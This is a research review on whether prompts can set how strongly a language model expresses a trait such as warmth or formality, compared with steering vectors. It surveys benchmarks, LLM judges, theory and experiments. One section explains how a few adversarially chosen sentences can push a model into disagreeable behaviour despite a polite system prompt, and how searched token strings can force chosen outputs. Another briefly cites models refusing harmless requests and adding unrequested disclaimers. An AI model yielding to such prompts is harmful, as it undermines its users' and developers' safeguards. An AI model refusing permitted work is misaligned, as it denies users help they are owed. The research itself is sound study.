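# Steerability and controllability in language models: can a prompt set how strongly a trait is expressed?

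## What steerability and controllability mean and how they are measured

People who build on large language models often care about manner as well as content. A clinic may want a warm assistant, a law firm may want a formal one, and a teacher may want an explanation that is only a little technical. Steerability is how far someone can move a model's behaviour toward or away from such a trait. Controllability is how accurately someone can obtain a chosen intensity of the trait, including the intensities between "not at all" and "as much as possible". A model that becomes effusive whenever a user asks for a little warmth is highly steerable but poorly controllable.

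The distinction matters for the claim that a fixed written prompt cannot give continuous control over how strongly a trait shows. A trait is any quality of generated text that a reader could recognise and rate, such as formality, humour or sycophancy (flattery and over-ready agreement). Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A system prompt is a written instruction that the developer places before the user's messages and that applies to the whole conversation. The weights are the numbers a model acquired in training, and they ordinarily stay the same while it is in use. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes from the weights and the text so far. The computation ends in logits, which are scores for every possible next token that a standard formula turns into probabilities. A prompt influences activations and logits only through its words.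 Other methods change the activations, logits or weights directly, usually with a number that sets the size of the change.

A fixed prompt, such as "Be warm" written once into a system prompt, has no adjustable part. Graded prompts, such as "Be slightly warm" and "Be extremely warm", or "Warmth: 3 out of 10", give a developer a series of wordings to choose from. A strength setting is a number outside the prompt that scales an intervention on the model. It might multiply a steering vector, which is a direction in the activations that a researcher adds to change behaviour, or it might multiply the effect that the words "Be warm" have on the logits. The claim that a prompt cannot set how strongly a trait is expressed is close to true by definition for a fixed prompt, but for graded prompts it can only be tested by measuring what each wording produces.

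### An unsettled vocabulary

Researchers do not use the two words consistently. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats them as synonyms, describing its benchmark, SteerEval, as a test of controllability in one place and of steerability in another. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) uses "controllability" in its title but tracks "linear steerability" through training, meaning the ability to adjust output by linear changes to a model's internal states. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) comes closer to the distinction above. Its "controllability experiment" varies the intensity of several methods from very low to very high and records how much extraversion results.

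Some researchers define steerability numerically. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, follow earlier work by Tan and colleagues and define it as a slope. Each of their test questions has two possible answers, one that shows the trait and one that does not. They subtract the logit of the answer without the trait from the logit of the answer with it. If the difference is 0, the two answers are equally likely; if it is 2, the trait answer is about seven times as likely. They then add a steering vector at several strengths, average the difference over the questions at each strength, and fit a straight line, whose slope is the steerability. The slope measures how much behaviour changes per unit of steering strength, but not whether anyone could set the behaviour to a chosen value. A very steep slope might even make that harder,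 since a small error in the strength would change the behaviour a lot.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses "steerable" as a category instead. A trait counts as steerable if its unsteered score is below 70 out of 100 and the strongest setting raises that score by at least 10 points on average, with an upward trend at one or more of the layers (stages of the model's computation) where the researchers intervened. A trait qualifies whether it rises from 5 to 15 or from 5 to 95. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) include accuracy in their definition. They measure steerability as the average distance between the text a user asked for and the text the model produced, so a lower number is better. This definition covers most of what controllability means above.

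"Fine-grained" also has two meanings. Xu and colleagues use it to describe how specific an instruction is, so "use the word hooray" is finer-grained than "show enthusiasm". Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, use it to describe degrees of a trait, which they number from 0 (absent) to 4 (maximal). A model could reliably insert "hooray" when asked and still be unable to express moderate enthusiasm.

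### The response curve and what good control needs

The response curve shows the measured intensity of a trait at each value of a strength setting, or at each level requested in words or numbers. Researchers have to measure this curve because the strength setting is not in units of behaviour. *Persona Dosing* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same strength can produce different intensities for different traits and in different models. Calibration means using the curve to find the setting that produces a desired intensity, so that a request for 60 gives about 60.

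A useful curve needs range, the distance between the lowest and highest intensities available. It also needs correct order, so that a higher request never yields less of the trait. Its spacing should be even, so that equal steps in the request produce equal steps in measured intensity, and it should be accurate, so that the measured intensity matches the number requested. The usual measure of accuracy is targeting error, the average absolute gap between requested and measured intensity.

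Consistency across inputs has to be measured separately, because each point on a response curve is normally an average. An average of 62 could come from ten answers that all score 62, or from six that score 100 and four that score 5. In the second case, no answer expresses the trait moderately. *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2024) therefore reports the spread of scores at each requested level as well as the error. Jin and colleagues aim for a mean over many questions and caution that individual answers can deviate from it.

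Another measure is whether changing one trait leaves the others unchanged. Chang and colleagues express this most clearly. They place each text in a space with one axis per trait, scaled from 0 to 1, and split the model's error into a part along the requested direction and a part at right angles to it. In an invented example, a user wants a text 0.4 harder to read and no more formal, but the model makes it 0.2 harder and 0.2 more formal. Miscalibration is the shortfall along the requested direction divided by the requested movement, here 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. The side effect is the sideways movement divided by the total movement, here 0.2 / 0.28, or about 0.71. In the group's rewriting test, the best model on this measure, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, had a median side effect of 0.718, so a typical rewrite moved about as far sideways as it did in the requested direction.

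Labroo and colleagues test whether traits can be controlled independently by asking for two at once. When Llama 3.2 11B turned structured data into sentences at a stated level of humour, the correlation between the requested and the judged order was 0.73. It fell to 0.17 when the prompt also named a randomly chosen level of persuasiveness. For Qwen3-14B, the correlation fell only from 0.90 to 0.81 on the same task, so the size of the drop depends a good deal on the model.

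Coherence, the last property, is how intelligible the text remains. It needs a separate score because a strong intervention can raise the trait score while making the text less coherent. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), coherence dropped to 49.3 when the researchers altered activations, compared with about 88 when they used prompts. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reports that, across all the models and steering methods in the study, fewer outputs are understeered and more are oversteered as strength increases, and the share of successes rises and then falls. The usable part of a response curve can therefore be much shorter than the whole curve. Some benchmarks combine coherence with other scores into one number. Xu and colleagues take the harmonic mean of three scores from 0 to 4, for the trait, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. A text with scores of 4, 4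 and 1 gets 2, whereas an ordinary average would give 3. This is a sensible penalty for poor prose, but a reader can't tell from the combined score alone whether the trait was weak or the prose was poor.

### Three invented models

The following numbers are made up for illustration. Someone asks three models for warmth at 20, 40, 60 and 80 on a 100-point scale, and a judge scores the results.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
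|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity when the request is 20 | 15 | 45 | 23 |
| Intensity when the request is 40 | 70 | 50 | 38 |
| Intensity when the request is 60 | 75 | 55 | 62 |
| Intensity when the request is 80 | 78 | 60 | 79 |
| Range | 63 | 15 | 56 |
| Rank correlation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slope | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| Mean targeting error | 13 | 15 | 2 |

Spearman's rank correlation depends only on order. It is 1 when the measured intensities rise in the same order as the requests, and −1 when they are in the reverse order. All three models score 1. Labroo and colleagues use this measure for controllability, so a value near 1 in their results means that the model put the levels in the right order, but it could have come from a model like any of the three in the columns above.

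The slope of the best-fit straight line shows that model B responds weakly, since its warmth rises by only a quarter of a point for each point requested. But the slope barely separates models A and C, at 0.97 and 0.96, even though A behaves almost like a switch. A's warmth jumps 55 points between the requests for 20 and 40, then rises only 8 points over the rest of the scale. Its slope is still steep because the lowest request produces little warmth and the highest produces a lot. Range is no better as a guide, since A has the widest range of the three.

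Targeting error distinguishes model C from the other two, but it gives A and B similar scores, 13 and 15, although they fail in opposite ways and need different remedies. Model B's output rises by 5 points for every step of 20 in the request, but if it stays between 45 and 60, relabelling the requests cannot produce a warmth of 20 or 80. Model A covers most of the scale, and calibration might fix it, provided that some request between 20 and 40 yields an intensity between 15 and 70. A researcher with a numerical strength setting can try the values in between, but one using graded prompts has to find a wording that produces an intensity in that range, and such a wording may not exist.

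Averaging can also make a model look more accurate than it is. If a researcher scored B only on requests inside its range, only the request for 60 would remain and the error would be 5. Jin and colleagues therefore report both the error and how many requests are reachable. Even model C, with an error of 2, could vary widely from answer to answer or become more formal whenever it became warmer, and the table would not show either problem.

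### Scoring the intensity of a trait

All these measures require a score for each text. For a few traits, a formula can compute it. Chang and colleagues compute reading difficulty from the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which depends on the length of words and sentences, and formality from the mix of parts of speech. A formula always gives the same text the same score, and anyone can check the result. Few people would accept a word count as a measure of warmth or humour, so for such traits most researchers use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares the outputs of another.

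The judge may apply a rubric, a written description of the trait with a scale from 0 to 100. Jin and colleagues prompt their judge, GPT-4.1-mini, to reply with a single number, then average the candidate numbers, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. Equal probabilities on 60 and 70, for example, give a score of 65. If less than a quarter of the probability falls on numbers, they treat the score as missing. A rubric gives an absolute level, which is needed to calculate targeting error. But the score depends on both the judge and the rubric, and Jin and colleagues treat intensity as a property of text under a specified judge. Readers may also not find the step from 20 to 40 as large as the step from 60 to 80.

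Pairwise comparison is a simpler task for the judge, which only has to decide which of two texts shows more of the trait. The order in which the judge reads the texts can still affect the answer. In early trials, Labroo and colleagues gave judges all five levels of a response at once, in shuffled order, and asked for a ranking. An unbiased judge would rank the first text lowest about 20% of the time. For humour, a Llama judge with 70 billion parameters did so in 39% of cases and a Qwen judge with 72 billion in 67%. In one of the two-trait settings the Qwen figure was 4%, so the bias varies too much to be simply subtracted. They switched to pairs, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and showed each pair in both orders. If the judge prefers text *i* both times, *i* gets 1 point. If it picks whichever text comes first both times, each text gets half a point. Position bias then produces ties, which make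 the ranking less precise, instead of false orderings.

Comparisons alone only put texts in order. The Elo system, which chess federations use to rank players, converts many comparisons into numerical ratings. A gap of 100 points means the higher-rated text should win a comparison 64% of the time. Zhou and colleagues, in their study of smooth control, rate texts this way with GPT-4 as the judge. On their scale for anger, "Let's work on this issue together" belongs near 860 and "I won't tolerate this madness!" near 2134. Elo ratings have no natural zero or maximum, so the researchers had to choose the bottom and top of the range before they could measure error, and that choice determines what counts as "half angry".

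Two studies checked how well such judges agree with people. Zhou and colleagues asked human annotators to compare pairs of sentences. The share who chose the higher-rated sentence was close to the Elo prediction across a wide range of rating gaps, though the match was worse when the weaker GPT-3.5 was the judge. In a much smaller check by Labroo and colleagues, three people each looked at six of the judge's rankings and said whether they agreed. Agreement scored 14 out of 18, with partial agreement counted as half. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small and the method is lenient, because people who see a ranking before giving their own view may go along with it.

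### Questionnaires and behaviour

Psychologists measure people's personalities largely by questionnaire, and many researchers have given the same questionnaires to language models. The model reads a statement such as "I am the life of the party" and rates how much it agrees. This takes little effort and produces clear scores on established traits. But these scores describe how the model answers questionnaires, while a developer who wants an extraverted assistant cares about the text it writes for users.

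The answers themselves have problems. *ActTraitBench* (2026), reviewing earlier work, reports that models tend to agree with statements, even ones that contradict each other (acquiescence bias), and that leading models often give different answers when researchers repeat the test later. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) is more favourable. It finds support for most of its hypotheses about the validity of model responses, with better results for the more capable models. Convergent validity (items for the same trait agree) held for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and LLaMA-3 but not for LLaMA-2, and discriminant validity (items for different traits stay apart) held for all four. These two kinds of validity concern only how answers relate to one another, so a model could pass both tests and still write in a way that its answers don't predict. The study also reports support for predictive and external validity, which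 challenges the sceptics more directly, but the models it covers are now old.

Studies that compare how models describe themselves with how they behave have mostly found a gap. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that the traits models reported were stable but did not consistently predict what the models did in behavioural tasks. Where there was a significant link, it often differed from the one found in people. One could argue that the questionnaires are at fault, since psychologists wrote them for people and some items involve activities, such as going to parties, that a language model does not take part in.

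Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested whether the gap between self-report and behaviour persists when the questionnaire is designed for language models. He wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers, and gave them 30 times to each of 25 models. The questionnaire had five factors that were reliable and replicated. He then collected 2,500 samples of open-ended behaviour, which 151 people and a group of LLM judges rated. The correlation between the models' self-reports and the human ratings was 0.09, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Verbosity was a partial exception, at 0.40. The gap therefore persisted, and a change in questionnaire score is poor evidence that a prompt has changed how strongly a trait is expressed in generated text.

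In the same data, human ratings of the models' behaviour correlated with LLM judges' ratings at 0.51, which is moderate. Judges may do better than this in control experiments, where researchers deliberately make texts differ a great deal, but they may do worse at separating a 50 from a 60. On one factor, responsiveness, the models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ones, and controlling for length and formatting did not remove the difference. Language models seem able to agree with each other about a trait for reasons that human readers do not share. Researchers who use a judge to score warmth or formality therefore need to check its scores against human ratings of that trait, preferably at the middle levels, where a small bias in the judge could look like a failure of control or hide one.

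## Theoretical arguments about what a prompt can set

If the weights, the sampling procedure and the user's message stay the same, one system prompt gives one probability distribution over answers. The model usually picks tokens at random, so some answers may be warmer than others, but the average warmth of that distribution is fixed. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) formalise this in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*. They describe a model's behaviour as the distribution of scores its answers get on a set of test questions, and prompting as a function that replaces each question with an adapted one. Each such function yields one distribution of scores.

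A developer who wants a different level of a trait has to write a different prompt. Prompts are separate strings, and no string lies halfway between "Be warm" and "Be very warm" in the way that 1.5 lies halfway between 1 and 2. Nothing guarantees that the second prompt yields more warmth than the first, or that "very" adds the same amount in every prompt. These facts do not prove that prompts cannot give continuous control. *Fusian* (2026), which controls personality by combining small trained additions to a model's weights, concludes from its experiments that prompt engineering is "insufficient for precise continuous control". But an experiment covers only the prompts that someone tried, so a claim about prompts in general needs an argument.

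Graded prompts aren't guaranteed to produce trait strengths in the right order, but they often do. The lack of a guarantee is therefore weak support for the claim that a prompt can't set how strongly a trait is expressed. *FATE-5* (2026) reports a strong correlation between requested and measured trait values for prompting in several settings, though it fell to 0.65 in one.

### How finely separate prompts can divide a scale

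In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) examine the consequences of text being made of discrete units, which they call the discrete bottleneck. If a model always picks the most likely token, each prompt leads to one text and one score, so there cannot be more distinct scores than prompts. There also cannot be more scores than possible texts, and this limit applies to steering vectors too. A steering strength can take any value between 1 and 2, but raising it can only switch the text from one string to another, so no method can make the warmth of a single answer vary continuously.

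The average intensity over many randomly sampled answers is different, because the probabilities of those answers can change by arbitrarily small amounts. Cheng and colleagues prove that the number of available inputs is then the only limit of this kind. A developer with twelve prompts can get at most twelve average intensities, whereas a continuous strength setting has no such limit.

However, a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10⁴⁴ strings of ten tokens, far more than the number of levels anyone needs. If an error of 5 points either way is acceptable on a 100-point scale, ten prompts with average intensities of 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95 would cover it. Cheng and colleagues include a similar tolerance in their definitions. For example, a text reaches a formality of one third if it scores within 0.05 of that value. Discreteness alone therefore does not rule out control as fine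 as anyone is likely to want.

The main difficulty is that nobody knows how to work out which wording will produce a given intensity. Billions of prompts may produce a warmth score of about 60, but a developer cannot identify them from their wording alone. A numerical strength setting also needs calibration, as Jin and colleagues stress, but it is much easier to search. If average warmth rises continuously from 40 at strength 1 to 70 at strength 2, a developer can find the strength that gives 60 by repeatedly halving the interval. If "Be warm" gives 40 and "Be very warm" gives 70, the developer has to guess at wordings such as "Be rather warm", any of which might score outside that range. Blending the model's predictions under the two prompts would allow intermediate settings, but the weight of the blend would then be a strength setting outside the text.

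Another argument for internal methods is that they can put a model into states that no prompt can. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a steering vector almost surely produces an internal state that no prompt would produce exactly. It does not follow that steering can produce an intensity of warmth that prompts cannot, because two different internal states can lead to the same average warmth. The paper leaves to future work how close a prompt could bring the model to a steered state.

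### What the existence results prove

Two theoretical papers from 2023 concern what prompts can make a model do. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) ask whether a prompt can bring out a behaviour that training has made rare. They score every text from −1 to 1 for a behaviour such as politeness, and treat the model as a mixture of two components, one that behaves badly and one that behaves well. The bad component has a weight α, which may be tiny but must be above zero. A prompt changes the weights because each sentence typical of the bad component makes that component more probable. β measures how strongly a sentence distinguishes the two components on average.

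Their main theorem says that a prompt exists which brings the model's average score to within ε of the worst behaviour guaranteed for the bad component. A sufficient length, in sentences, is

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4).

Suppose α is one in a hundred million, β is 10 and ε is 0.1. The formula gives 2.2, so three sentences are enough. If the bad component were ten thousand times rarer, the formula would give 3.1. Rarity offers little protection because the result depends on α only through its logarithm. These values of α and β lie within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models. Nobody can extract the components of a real model, so the researchers used a copy of Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned to be disagreeable, as a substitute for the bad component. When they fed sentences from this copy to the ordinary chat model, it became disagreeable after roughly three sentences,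 as the fitted values predicted. A system prompt asking for good behaviour delayed the change by about one sentence.

The theorem is about pushing behaviour to an extreme, so it is a result about steerability, and its implications for setting intermediate levels are less encouraging. Under the mixture assumption, a β of 10 means that each additional sentence multiplies the odds of the bad component by about 22,000 on average. Adding one sentence to a prompt can therefore easily take it from almost no effect to almost the full effect. The bound that Wolf and colleagues derive for average behaviour is also an S-curve, which falls steeply around one particular prompt length.

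Even if a prompt put a trait's average strength exactly in the middle of its range, the individual answers would not necessarily be moderate. In one experiment, the model's answers were either disagreeable or avoided being disagreeable. A user who wanted mildly disagreeable answers would rarely get them.

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and chose a target token for each. They then searched by computer for a string of at most ten tokens, not necessarily meaningful, that would make the target the model's most likely next token when placed before the passage. When the target was the token that actually came next in the article, the search succeeded at least 97% of the time in all three models tested (Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b). For the 75 tokens that the model already considered most likely, it succeeded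 at least 85% of the time. For targets drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking of tokens by likelihood, it succeeded 46% of the time on Falcon-7b. Four tokens or fewer were sometimes enough to turn one of the least likely tokens into the most likely one.

These percentages are lower bounds, since a failed search does not prove that no working prompt exists. The paper also proves an upper limit on how far a prompt can move the output of a single attention layer, the part of the model that passes information between tokens. This limit grows in proportion to the prompt's length. If the layer's output without a prompt is further than the limit from the desired output, no prompt of that length can produce the desired output.

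A prompt succeeds here if it makes the target the most likely token. A prompt that gives the target a probability of 0.3 succeeds if every other token is below 0.3, and so does a prompt that gives it 0.99. To set how strongly a trait is expressed, a prompt would have to control that probability, over whole answers as well as single tokens. Bhargava and colleagues list a demanding version of this task, matching the model's output distribution to a desired one, among their open problems.

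Miehling and colleagues object that neither paper describes what the effective prompts look like, and that Wolf and colleagues do not explain how to find them. The second objection seems a little harsh, because the proof builds its prompt by drawing sentences from the bad component. But a developer using this method needs a second model that already shows the behaviour, and the method is still meant to push the behaviour to its extreme.

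### Reaching a level and getting the level requested

Cheng and colleagues address the question of degree more directly, by separating three properties that developers often take for granted. A level of a trait is reachable if some available input produces it from a given starting point. It is controllable, in their terms, if it is reachable from every starting point, such as every way a conversation might have opened. Calibration, as before, means that the output matches the request.

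The researchers use sampling to estimate the reachable levels. They divide the scale into N bins and ignore any bin that a random request hits with a probability below p. The chance that m independent requests all miss a given bin is at most (1 − p)^m, so the chance that they miss at least one of the N bins is at most N(1 − p)^m. With 100 bins and p = 0.05, 149 requests bring this bound below 5%. The method requires no knowledge of the model's internals. The researchers repeat it from many conversation openings and keep the levels reachable from at least 90% of them.

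In the main experiment, three small models were asked for a story with a given percentage of formality, and a trained classifier scored the result. After a miss, the next message told the model whether the text was too formal or too informal and gave the requested and measured scores. Without worked examples in the prompt, no model covered the whole scale within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Qwen3-4B was the most accurate, with a median error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger models did better, but only up to a point. Without examples, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters had an average error of about 0.25, compared with 0.33 for picking formality at random.

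The transcripts show uneven control. When asked for 25.65% formality, Qwen3-4B first wrote a sentence that scored 12.27 and, after feedback, one that scored 25.24. When asked for 96.31%, it wrote four texts that all scored between 99.6 and 99.8, despite feedback after each one that it was too formal. The model easily reached the top of the scale but had trouble making small adjustments there. The gap between range and accuracy was wider in a test of image generators, where two models covered the full range of colour saturation but the correlation between requested and actual saturation stayed below 0.1.

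These findings about graded prompts hold only for the prompt templates, scorer and conversation openings that the researchers chose. A level that a model never reached in these dialogues might be easy to reach with another template. The models are also small by current standards.

### Examples as evidence

A theory of how a prompt's effect grows with its length could help predict how strongly a prompt will make a model express a trait. Models can pick up a behaviour from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, a process called in-context learning. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) treats this as Bayesian updating. The model starts with some degree of belief that it should act out a certain persona, and each example adds evidence for that persona. The natural unit for this belief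 is log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.5, and −4 to about 0.02.

In an invented case, a persona starts at log-odds of −4 and every statement in the prompt adds 1.5, which gives the first row of probabilities below. A developer who wants 0.45 cannot get it, because two statements give 0.27 and three give 0.62. A given change in log-odds moves a probability most when the probability is near one half, so the steps are largest there and a target in the middle of the range is easier to miss than one near 0 or 1.

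| Statements in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if each statement adds 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Probability if total evidence is 1.5 × √(number of statements) | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.34 |

The developer could still get 0.45 with a third statement that adds 0.8 instead of 1.5. Such a statement may well exist, but someone would have to know its weight. In the same theory, a steering vector adds an amount proportional to its strength, so a vector that adds 0.4 per unit would add 0.8 at a strength of 2.

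Constant steps are also a simplification. Earlier studies found that additional examples contribute less and less, so Bigelow and colleagues let the evidence grow with a power of the number of examples that is below 1. In slightly simplified notation, their formula is

log-odds = b + a × m + g × N^d,

where b is the starting belief, m the steering strength, N the number of examples and d the power. The second row of the table uses the same invented numbers with d = 0.5. The probability now passes one half only at the eighth statement, and each step near the middle is about 7 points. Whether one more statement overshoots the target thus depends on a and b less than on g and d, which differ between models and personas. With strong diminishing returns, counting statements can be a fairly fine control. Miehling and colleagues use the number of persona statements in just this way, as a "steering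 budget".

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas that models normally avoid, including psychopathy and narcissism. Each prompt held up to 128 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", answered as the persona would. They then measured the probability that the model would answer a new question the same way. They fitted the formula to results at some steering strengths and used it to predict results at others. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98, and it was almost the same for two other models of similar size. The formula also predicted how many examples would raise the probability above one half. It fitted a 70-billion-parameter Llama model equally well, but that model adopted the personas after only a few examples, which leaves fewer intermediate levels that the number of examples can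 set.

This is good support for the S-shaped curve, with some limits. The researchers estimated the four constants from measured behaviour, so a developer would have to do the same for each model and persona before using the formula to choose a prompt. The formula failed at high steering strengths, where the answers drifted towards chance. It also describes averages over many prompts better than single prompts.

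Whether models really update beliefs is more doubtful. When the order of the data does not matter, a Bayesian learner's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing more data, because any change it can foresee should already be included in its current prediction. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests this property and reports violations in language models. It also reports that uncertainty did not shrink with more data as Bayesian theory requires, and it rejects the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. The formula may still describe the curve, especially since its discount for later examples already corrects the simplest Bayesian model.

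For trait intensity, a bigger problem is that the theory has only two options, the persona and its absence. A probability of 0.62 means that the model would agree with a psychopath's statement 62% of the time, which is different from writing in a moderately psychopathic way. The theory also doesn't account for degree words. Training text contains many slightly warm letters, and a model may have learned slight warmth as a separate concept, which "Be slightly warm" could invoke directly instead of acting as weak evidence for full warmth. In that case, the steep middle of the curve would not be an obstacle, because the model would not have to stop halfway between two extremes. Bigelow and colleagues leave concepts with more than two values to future work.

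## Experiments with one fixed instruction

A fixed prompt gives a model one average trait intensity only as long as the rest of the input does not change. An experiment can measure how far the prompt moves that average from its starting point, and whether the average stays the same when the questions change or the conversation gets longer. Miehling and colleagues measured how far the average moves, using a benchmark built on their definition of behaviour as a distribution of scores.

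### How the benchmark works

The benchmark uses short first-person statements that Anthropic published for 133 traits, opinions and goals. For example, "It is important to be kind" counts towards agreeableness, and "I am cold and aloof" counts against it. Miehling and colleagues kept 32 of these dimensions, including extraversion, political liberalism and moral nihilism. For each direction of each dimension, they reserved 100 statements for prompts and 200 for testing, so no test statement appeared in a model's instructions.

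In the system prompt, the researchers told the model that it abides by certain principles, then listed statements drawn at random from one side of one dimension. The number of statements is the steering budget. In the user's message, they asked the model whether a new statement was something it would say. They compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and recorded only the more likely answer, so a "yes" that was barely more likely than "no" counted the same as one that was certain.

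Every answer added to a tally for or against the trait, with more weight for statements whose label was more certain. The two tallies define a beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 that shows which probabilities of answering in line with the trait fit the data. One curve describes the model without steering statements and another describes it with them. To compare curves, the researchers used the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one curve into the other. For narrow curves, this is roughly the difference between their averages. The index for movement towards a trait is

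(distance from start to maximum − distance from steered result to maximum) / (distance from minimum to maximum).

The downward index uses the minimum in the same way. Suppose a model starts at 0.8 for agreeableness. If one prompt raises it to 0.9, the upward index is about 0.1, and if another lowers it to 0.3, the downward index is about 0.5. An index can be negative, because a prompt sometimes moves a model the wrong way.

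### Skewed starts and unequal movement

The six models, all small and from 2024 or earlier, started far from neutral on many dimensions. Without steering, Llama 3 8B scored 0.98 for agreeableness, 0.99 for political liberalism and 0.27 for psychopathy. Phi-3 mini scored 0.99 for both agreeableness and conscientiousness. The models were easier to steer away from traits than towards them. The table gives the average movement for personality traits when the prompt contained a single statement.

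| Model | Towards the trait | Away from the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Granite 7B | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Granite 13B | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Phi-3 medium | 0.23 | 0.45 |

Miehling and colleagues attribute the limited steerability of these models both to their skewed starting points and to an asymmetry in how they respond. This index makes the two hard to separate because it divides by the whole range instead of by how far the model can still move. A model that starts at 0.98 cannot move up by more than about 0.02, however responsive it is.

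The starting scores suggest that much of the asymmetry comes from having more room to move down than up, at least for Llama 3 8B. Its average starting score over the 32 dimensions is 0.75, which leaves 0.25 above and 0.75 below. Averaged over four groups of dimensions, one statement moved the score up by 0.22 and down by 0.56, which is most of the room in each direction. This comparison is rough because the four groups leave out some of the 32 dimensions. Granite 7B started at an average of 0.68 but moved only 0.05 up and 0.16 down, less than a quarter of the room in either direction, which looks like real resistance to prompting.

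### Why a steep start leaves few levels

Miehling and colleagues also found that more statements generally produced more movement. The more advanced models moved further and levelled off after fewer statements. The researchers think these models infer the intended persona from very few statements, so the rest are redundant. Extra statements sometimes reduced the effect, particularly for Phi-3 medium, possibly because developers train some models to resist prompts that contain many examples of bad behaviour.

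A curve that flattens early is good for steerability, since a developer needs little text to move the model most of the way, but it is a drawback for controllability. In the averages above, Llama 3 8B scores about 0.75 with no statements, 0.97 with one statement for a trait and 0.19 with one against it. A developer who can only choose the number of statements therefore cannot get an average score between 0.19 and 0.75. Some individual statements may have weaker effects and produce scores in that range, but the benchmark draws statements at random and averages over them. Mixing statements for and against a trait might also produce intermediate scores, but the benchmark never does this.

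The free-form answers in the paper show a similar jump. When asked whether it often starts arguments, Llama 3 8B without steering replied that, as an AI, it has no personal interactions. With one steering statement about ignoring other people's needs, it replied that it loves to stir the pot. Two more statements, about being pushy and callous, made little obvious difference, although GPT-4o, acting as a judge, ranked the answer with three statements as the least agreeable.

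The low scores in the table are now mainly of historical interest. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, ran the benchmark on five open-weight models and added the upward and downward indices together, so that the maximum is 1. With one statement, the total was 0.60 for Qwen 2.5 7B, 0.76 for Qwen 2.5 32B and 0.82 for Olmo 3.1 32B. With five statements, all five models scored between 0.85 and 0.93. Llama 3.1 8B, which both groups tested, scored 0.76 with one statement, close to the table's 0.79 for personality traits. In the original study, Granite 7B totalled only 0.21. Prompts can move these later models across most of the scale, and amplifying the system prompt during decoding moves them further. But Olmo covers 82% of the scale with one statement and gains only 11 points from the next four, so adding statements adjusts even less of the scale in the later models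 than in the earlier ones.

A high score also does not guarantee that a model will play an assigned role. Qwen 2.5 14B scored 0.92 with five statements, but when Dong and colleagues told it to answer school mathematics problems as a low-proficiency student, it got 91% of them right, compared with 92.5% as a high-proficiency student. Olmo 3.1 32B did distinguish the two roles, getting 19% right as the weak student and 89% as the strong one. It is impossible to say whether 19% is right for a weak student, because the instruction named no level. The benchmark's prompts also don't specify a level, such as an agreeableness of 0.6, so no targeting error can be calculated. The benchmark measures how far a prompt moves a model, and a model could score close to 1 without ever expressing a trait to a moderate degree.

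### Variation between runs

A fixed prompt might keep a trait at a steady level even if it cannot be used to choose that level. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stable Personas*, using personas with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms. They chose ADHD because it departs from behaviour typical in training data, so a model's tendency to slip back towards average or agreeable responses should be noticeable. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, each wrote 50 accounts of a workday for each persona in each of three wordings. Three LLM judges rated each account from 0 to 36 without seeing the instructions. On a sample of 20 accounts, their ratings agreed closely with those of five psychologists.

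The average scores were 0.35 for the low persona, 15.6 for the moderate one and 20.0 for the high one. Scores for the moderate persona varied most, with a standard deviation of 3.8 compared with 2.7 for the high persona. Scores ranged from about 6 to 24 for the moderate persona and from 12 to 26 for the high one, so some "moderate" accounts showed more symptoms than some "high" ones.

The researchers suggest that extreme instructions give a model a clearer anchor. But these figures pool all the models and wordings, and the intensity produced by "moderate" differed between models, averaging 10.0 in Claude's accounts and 18.6 in GPT 5.1's. After the researchers accounted for persona, model and wording, only 7% of the variance remained as differences between repeated runs. A fixed prompt therefore gives a reasonably stable intensity for one model and one task, but that intensity depends on the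 model.

### Drift over a conversation

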